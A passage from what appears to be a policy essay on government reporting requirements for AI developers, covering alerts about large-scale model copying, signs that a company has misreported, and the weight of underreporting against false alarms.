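Requiring every small AI firm to report would be a poor solution. Most of them have nothing an agency needs, and the few that do may not have run the tests that would reveal it. Larger developers are a better source of warning. Copying a model's behavior usually requires collecting its answers to a great many questions, and the model's owner may notice an account that asks them on an unusual scale. Adding large-scale copying to the list of urgent alerts would add little to companies' burden and would warn officials that an inexpensive copy might soon exist. The alert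 would not help if a start-up copied an open model that it ran on its own computers.

Under the reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues proposed, a small firm might voluntarily send a notice to receive warnings about flaws in its own safeguards. Honest firms that worry about safety would be the most likely to do so.

### A company that misreports

Some false answers would come to light. A notice that lists no planned runs looks odd if the company has just rented 100,000 chips. A released model that performs far better than the last reported one suggests the company skipped an update. A victim of a break-in may trace it to a developer that had signed a statement of no change. The company would have to keep the records behind its answers, as ARI proposes, so officials could later establish what it knew and when.

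A short report makes it harder for a company to rely on favorable wording. If the company says that it monitors its agents, the government can ask what share of its training runs that monitoring covers, and the executive who signs the answer takes a much greater risk by giving a false number than by giving a vague sentence.

Companies' failure to report problems remains the serious weakness, because officials mostly ask follow-up questions after an alarm. Suppose companies conceal so many problems that reports catch only 40% of real cases, while the false alarm rate stays at 10%. Even with follow-up inquiries, the expected cost rises from 5.9 to about 13.1, whereas a fivefold increase in false alarms raised it only to 7.3. A government that can ask questions should therefore worry much more about underreporting than about false alarms. It should publicly thank developers whose alerts turn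 out to be mistaken and penalize only deliberate failures to report.

Unprompted questions help somewhat, since a company can't know which subject officials will choose. If officials examine two of the seven items in detail each year, there is a 29% chance each year that they will look at an item the company lied about, and they might still accept a false explanation. Employees are probably a better safeguard. A one-page notice is short enough for a company to show to the senior staff whose work it describes, and any of them could see that a line was wrong. A lie could still last for years if only three executives knew about it and it concerned a model that only a small team used.
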